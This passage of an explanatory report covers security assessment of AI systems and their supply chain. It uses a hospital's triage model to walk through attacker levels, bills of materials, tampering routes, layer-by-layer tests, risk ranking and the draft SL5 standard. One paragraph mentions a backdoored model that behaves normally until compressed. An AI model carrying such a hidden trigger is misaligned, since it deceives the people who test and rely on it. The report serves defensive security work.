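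Ordinary security assessments often overlook harms like the first one, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), by Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They say attackers traditionally try to gain higher privileges, move through a network or copy data. Someone attacking an AI system may instead want to slow it down, make it less accurate, or make it raise so many false alarms that people stop trusting it. A tester at the hospital could correctly report that no patient records had left the network and still miss an altered model.

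Smith and Ingram also argue that an attacker who can get access will often find it more practical to break into the hardware and software around a model than to use the mathematical attacks on its inputs that are common in the research literature. If they are right, the hospital shouldn't spend its whole testing budget on trick prompts.

### Choosing the attacker

The hospital next decides which attackers it is trying to stop. It could use RAND's operational capacity levels, which run from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5). Criminal gangs regularly attack hospitals, so OC3, the level that includes them, is a reasonable choice. A company that trains leading models has to consider states, because its data centres hold weights, algorithms and training data in one place. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026)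 calls this concentration of value unprecedented.

The choice of which attackers to prepare for determines how thorough the later steps need to be. A hospital preparing for criminals can skip X-raying its circuit boards and spend the money on password security. A developer that prepares only for criminals shouldn't tell its government that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

RAND matched its five kinds of attacker with five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights.

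| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop | What the level asks for when protecting insights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security measures |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Good industry practice |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disgruntled insiders | Classified information, divided networks, checks on suppliers, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Ordinary state operations | Isolated and shielded offices, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
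| SL5 | The strongest states' top-priority operations | Stricter separation of people, information and systems |

The claim for SL5 is weaker than the table suggests, since its defences need only be ones that could "plausibly" stop such an operation.

A company can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. But the measures for protecting insights are added to those for weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it. At the higher levels, protecting insights is also more disruptive, because they spread through conversation.

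The scales describe what each level of protection requires, and the company chooses which level to aim for. Like RAND's scores for attack methods, they cover only theft, so a high level wouldn't show that the hospital's model is safe from tampering, although many of the same defences would help against it.

### Listing the components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each package with its version and supplier, and a hardware bill of materials does the same for chips, boards and other parts. An AI bill of materials adds the models and the data that went into them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their dependencies.

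Governments have since agreed on what the lists should contain. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI in seven groups: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. In July, CISA and partner agencies in other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that the July document replaces the US minimum elements from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI and software used over the internet.

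The G7 list includes a hash of the model, which the hospital could use to check its copy. It also includes the earlier model the developer started from, so the hospital would know to check its own model if a flaw were found in the earlier one. Another item is the stage of development at which the list was made. This matters because a list drawn up from public source code may not match the finished package, as in both LiteLLM attacks.

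The list has the least detail on the lower layers. Of its 50 elements, 23 describe models and datasets and only two describe infrastructure. One covers software, including firmware, and the other is a link to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists. If the server's manufacturer hasn't made one, the hospital would have to open a server and list the parts, and it still might not be able to identify every chip.

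The G7 elements are voluntary, and the working group says a bill of materials isn't enough by itself, because someone has to connect it to a source of warnings about new flaws. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects the elements to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Who can change each one

For each listed component, the assessor asks who can change it, how, and whether anyone would notice, since its name and version don't show this. Often programs can change a component as well as people can, such as an installer that fetches the newest version every night.

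The model's developer can publish a new version, and two engineers at the hospital can install it. Anyone who administers the storage can overwrite the model file. An intruder who controls a baseboard management controller (BMC) or a network card may be able to change the weights in memory. The server's manufacturer can send new firmware, and a technician from the data centre can open the server's case.

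The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group, highlights the risk of tampering between stages of a model's development and deployment. Different teams usually train a model, adapt it to a task and put it into service, storing it between stages. An insider who can write to that storage could alter the model without touching any code. The guidance recommends signing every checkpoint and verifying the signature before the next stage.

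Converting a model can leave another such gap. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer bits each so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which a malicious model behaves normally until someone compresses it this way. The hospital therefore needs to test the converted model, even if it has already tested the original.

Old file formats can also undo a fix. Smith and Ingram describe a weakness in Keras, a library for building models, that let a model file run code. Newer versions have a safe mode, but they still load files from older versions unsafely. The attack would therefore still work even if a bill of materials correctly showed that the library was up to date.

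### Finding shared points of failure

Once the map is finished, the assessor can ask, for each person, company, key and building on it, what an attacker could do by controlling it alone. An administrator's login that opens the BMCs, the storage and the build system deserves more protection than any one of those systems. The security of the model developer's Hugging Face account may matter more to the hospital than the security of its own front door.

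Backups need the same check, since two servers in one room share a cooling system and can both go down if it fails. A spare copy of the model protects against tampering only if no one who can change the original can also change the copy.

### Testing each layer

Each layer calls for different tests, and the owner can't always carry them out alone.

| Layer | Suitable tests | Whose consent the owner may need |
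|---|---|---|
| Packages and build system | Compare installed files with recorded hashes; rebuild a release and look for differences | None, on its own systems |
| Model files | Load them on an isolated machine; test the answers before and after conversion | None, in most cases |
| Inference servers and networks | Scan from the internet and from inside; try a controlled break-in | The cloud company's, if it rents the machines |
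| BMCs and firmware | Check versions, hashes and settings; try to reach a BMC from an ordinary server | The manufacturer's, to see source code |
| GPU memory | Confirm that error correction and the IOMMU are on; try Rowhammer on a spare card | The cloud company's, if it rents the card |
| Chips | Review the maker's evidence; inspect samples | The manufacturer's, to see design files |
| Power and cooling | Switch to backup power on a planned date; rehearse a cooling failure | The building operator's |

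Some tests are dangerous to run on a system that is in use. A Rowhammer test can put a card out of service, and a badly planned power test can cause an outage. Cloud companies commonly let customers attack the machines they rent but forbid tests that could overload shared equipment.

A customer has the most influence before signing a contract. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cybersecurity centre, advises buyers to write audit rights into their contracts and to specify who is responsible for what. A hospital that buys four servers is unlikely to get a chip company's design files, whatever its contract says. But it can ask whether someone independent has reviewed them, or choose a supplier that publishes its firmware's source code.

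Performance tests can catch some tampering that a hash check misses. Each week, the hospital could give the running model 500 old messages whose urgency doctors have already judged, and compare its answers with theirs. ASD's ACSC warns that the comparison is worthless if an attacker can alter the test set too, so the hospital should keep the set on a separate system. It should also keep the messages secret, because an attacker who knew them could make the altered model answer them correctly.

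The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which functions a model's software calls during development, then looking for new ones once the model is in service. If the hospital's model has only read messages and returned a label, an attempt to open a network connection would be a clear warning. The method works only if the record is fairly complete and free of malicious behaviour. Otherwise it will miss attacks or raise constant false alarms.

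### Ranking the risks, with invented figures

Suppose the hospital's assessor finds two ways criminals could alter the weights within a year. The probabilities in this example are invented.

The first route goes through the management network. The assessor estimates that an intruder has a 0.2 chance of reaching that network, a 0.3 chance of then taking over a device that can write to the server's memory, and a 0.5 chance of then changing the weights. Each figure assumes that the previous step succeeded, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

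The second route is a malicious software package. The assessor estimates a 0.1 chance that the hospital installs one and a 0.4 chance that an installed package changes the weights, so the chance that a package changes the weights by this route is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

If the two routes are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.931, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.069.

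The hospital can make only one fix this month. If it enforces memory protection with the IOMMU and checks the setting after every restart, the assessor thinks the last step of the first route will fall from 0.5 to 0.05. That lowers the risk from the first route to 0.003 and the total to 0.043. If the hospital instead delays and checks new packages, the risk from the second route halves to 0.02 and the total drops to 0.049. Memory protection looks slightly better, even though it addresses the smaller risk, because it removes nearly all of that risk.

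The ranking depends heavily on the guesses. If the chance of reaching the management network is below about 0.15, rather than 0.2, the package fix ranks higher. An assessor who can't tell which figure is closer should treat the fixes as roughly equal and choose the cheaper one, or spend a day finding out how well the network is separated.

The assessor then learns that one administrator's password gives access to the management network, the BMCs and the system that approves packages. Anyone who stole it could log in, turn off memory protection and install any package. The three steps of the first route are no longer separate obstacles, and the two routes are no longer independent, because the same stolen password gives access to both.

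Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that someone steals and uses this password, and that the attack then always succeeds. The earlier figures still apply to attackers who don't have it, so the total chance of a successful attack becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.069, or about 0.115.

| What the hospital does | Total if the routes are independent | Total with the shared password |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.069 | 0.115 |
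| Enforces memory protection | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| Halves the package risk | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| Cuts the chance of password theft to 0.005 | No effect | 0.073 |

Protecting the password, which wasn't on the original list, is now the best single fix. The hospital could require a physical security key to log in and give the three systems separate accounts. Memory protection still helps, but it removes about a fifth of the total risk instead of more than a third.

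Published risk rankings can help an assessor decide where to begin. The security company Lava has produced a prioritised list of AI data-centre risks with example attacks and defences, according to SecurityWeek. It notes that a shortage of GPUs pushes some new data centres towards processors with weaker isolation. A general list won't include details such as the hospital's shared password, so it can't replace the map of who can change what.

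### Fixing and repeating

After a fix, the assessor should repeat the test that exposed the problem, because a first repair can be incomplete, as Nvidia's was for its Container Toolkit.

Audits usually describe a system as it was on a single day. Guo and Tomlinson argue that this works poorly for AI, because companies update their models often and spread their data over many machines. They want a record made automatically every time someone accesses the data. Few hospitals could manage that, but most could repeat the relevant part of an assessment when they install a new model or firmware, change supplier, or lose an administrator.

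The hospital also needs to rehearse its recovery. If it has never reloaded the model from a clean copy, it doesn't know whether that takes ten minutes or two days, or whether the copy works.

### Which official guidance to use

Guidance from ASD's ACSC is the easiest starting point for an organisation that buys its AI. Agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, helped to release it. It gives a key question for each type of risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" Its short section on hardware says most of the risks mirror those of conventional systems and recommends familiar measures such as signed firmware, verified start-up and a separate management network with its own logins.

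This is mostly compatible with Smith and Ingram's view that ordinary assessments miss what is special about AI. The hospital's BMC needs the same defences as any other BMC, but the list of things an attacker might do after taking it over is different.

The Coalition for Secure AI's approach is more useful to a company that trains or adapts models. It divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and covers each throughout a model's development and use. The coalition also points out that it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a failure because so many parties contribute to an AI system. The G7 elements are narrower because they describe what information to collect but not how to judge it.

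NIST's SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) offers more detailed controls for high-performance computing, which includes the clusters that train AI. It adapts 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue so that they don't slow the machines down more than necessary. It builds on the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, which NIST intends for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm. An operator worried about a state's top-priority operation would need stronger controls.

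NIST's supply-chain guide, SP 800-161, covers suppliers of every kind of technology. An organisation that follows it manages supplier risk at the level of the whole enterprise, each line of work and each individual system. The guide suits a large buyer with a purchasing department better than a start-up, and it doesn't cover problems specific to AI, such as a secretly retrained model.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft comes closest to a guide for AI data centres, but it covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. So an operator that followed it perfectly could still lose its service to a hacked cooling controller. NIST is developing a broader framework, and the agenda of its July 2026 workshop (NIST (2026)) also lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a standard for SL5.

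### How close anyone is to SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft's acknowledgements include security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that this doesn't mean they endorse everything in it.

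The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features. Under the draft, the whole development network stays disconnected from the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in "enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data would hold even if an attacker defeated every other defence. At one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to leak.

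The same limit would also hinder the company's own work. When one model is trained across several sites, the sites must exchange huge amounts of data, and under the draft anything above the limit would have to be moved on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. Links between buildings for less sensitive work would use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.

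Current chips also fall short of the draft's recommendations. Under the draft, an accelerator should protect its own memory even if the rest of the server is compromised, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the main processor for this. Current designs also don't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. The draft recommends that AI companies negotiate with chip makers early, since new hardware features take years to develop.

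Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 data centres that only run finished models, and says that operators could build them now with proven technology. One component is the data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. The Task Force's later date is consistent with this, because protecting a finished model is simpler than protecting the researchers, experiments and training runs that produce the next one. So far these efforts have produced designs and a draft standard, and no AI company has publicly shown that it meets SL5.

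### What an assessment can't measure

Many organisations rank flaws by their published severity scores, which range from 0 to 10. These scores don't account for where the software runs. The flaw in Nvidia's monitoring tool scored 8.2, but it is a minor problem for a hospital whose firewall hides the tool. Users can adjust a score to their own circumstances, though many don't. A score also covers one flaw at a time, so it can understate a chain like the three small mistakes in Nvidia's Triton. A weakness without a CVE number, such as Rowhammer on GPUs, may not appear in the ranking at all.

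Closed firmware also limits what an assessment can establish. An owner can confirm that a device runs the version its maker published, but usually can't read the source code to see whether that version is safe. Skilled researchers can study the compiled program instead, as Nvidia's team did with AMI's firmware, but this is slow and can miss flaws.

An attacker can also falsify what the assessor sees, as the miners did when they made busy GPUs look idle. Accidental errors also complicate the assessment. Guo and Tomlinson warn that some defective chips pass the factory's tests and then occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. A wrong answer from the hospital's model might therefore come from sabotage, a faulty chip or an ordinary mistake by the model, and the hospital might never find out which.

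Probabilities are hardest to estimate for attacks by states. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there is no public record of how often states try to steal or alter AI models. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 20 companies had each guarded a valuable model for three years and none had reported a theft, that would still be statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 5% per company per year. If companies noticed only half of all thefts, the figure would be nearly 10%.

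For this reason, an assessor should give ranges for state attacks, or instead ask how many separate things an attacker would have to defeat and how soon someone would notice. The hospital can answer those questions from its own map, without guessing what a foreign government wants.

### Who should see the results

A full assessment of a leading AI company would also serve as a good plan for attacking the company, because it would list firmware versions, untested components and the people with the most access. An attacker could use even a detailed bill of materials to work out which flaws to look for. RAND accepts that companies have information about their security that they can't responsibly publish.

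But RAND also sees a danger in leaving everything to the company. If the model could endanger the public, one security team's odd view of the threat has consequences far beyond the company. Customers and governments have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the defences work.

One compromise is to let an independent assessor see everything and publish only a summary. The summary could state how capable an attacker the assessor considered, which layers were tested, the date, and whether any serious problem remained open after a deadline. It should also say what the assessor wasn't allowed to test, because a company can get a clean result by leaving out its weakest system.

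Since 2014 the Bank of England has run a scheme called CBEST, in which approved testers imitate real attackers against the live systems of important financial firms. Regulators see the results but publish only general lessons. A similar scheme for AI could compare companies using the same method, which separate private audits rarely do.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a larger role for governments. Auditors of the biggest data centres would receive continuous, anonymised reports on how customers use the centres. The reports would mainly serve to detect unauthorised training runs, but they would also make outside inspection routine. According to the paper, companies aiming for the top of SL4 and SL5 would probably also need advice from their country's intelligence agencies.

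That help would be valuable because those agencies know about attacks that have never become public and can vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can. Thiergart and colleagues suggest providing it through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, asks governments to begin with a simpler step, setting a standard based on the best current practice and tightening it in phases. Without a standard, a government inspector would have little to measure a company against.

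Government assessors would also have a conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a widely used BMC may prefer to keep it secret for use in its own operations, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws. Foreign customers may not trust a US certificate, because the NSA once opened shipments of Cisco equipment to tamper with it. A civilian body could instead run the assessments with experts borrowed from the agencies, and be legally required to report every flaw to the manufacturer within a fixed time.
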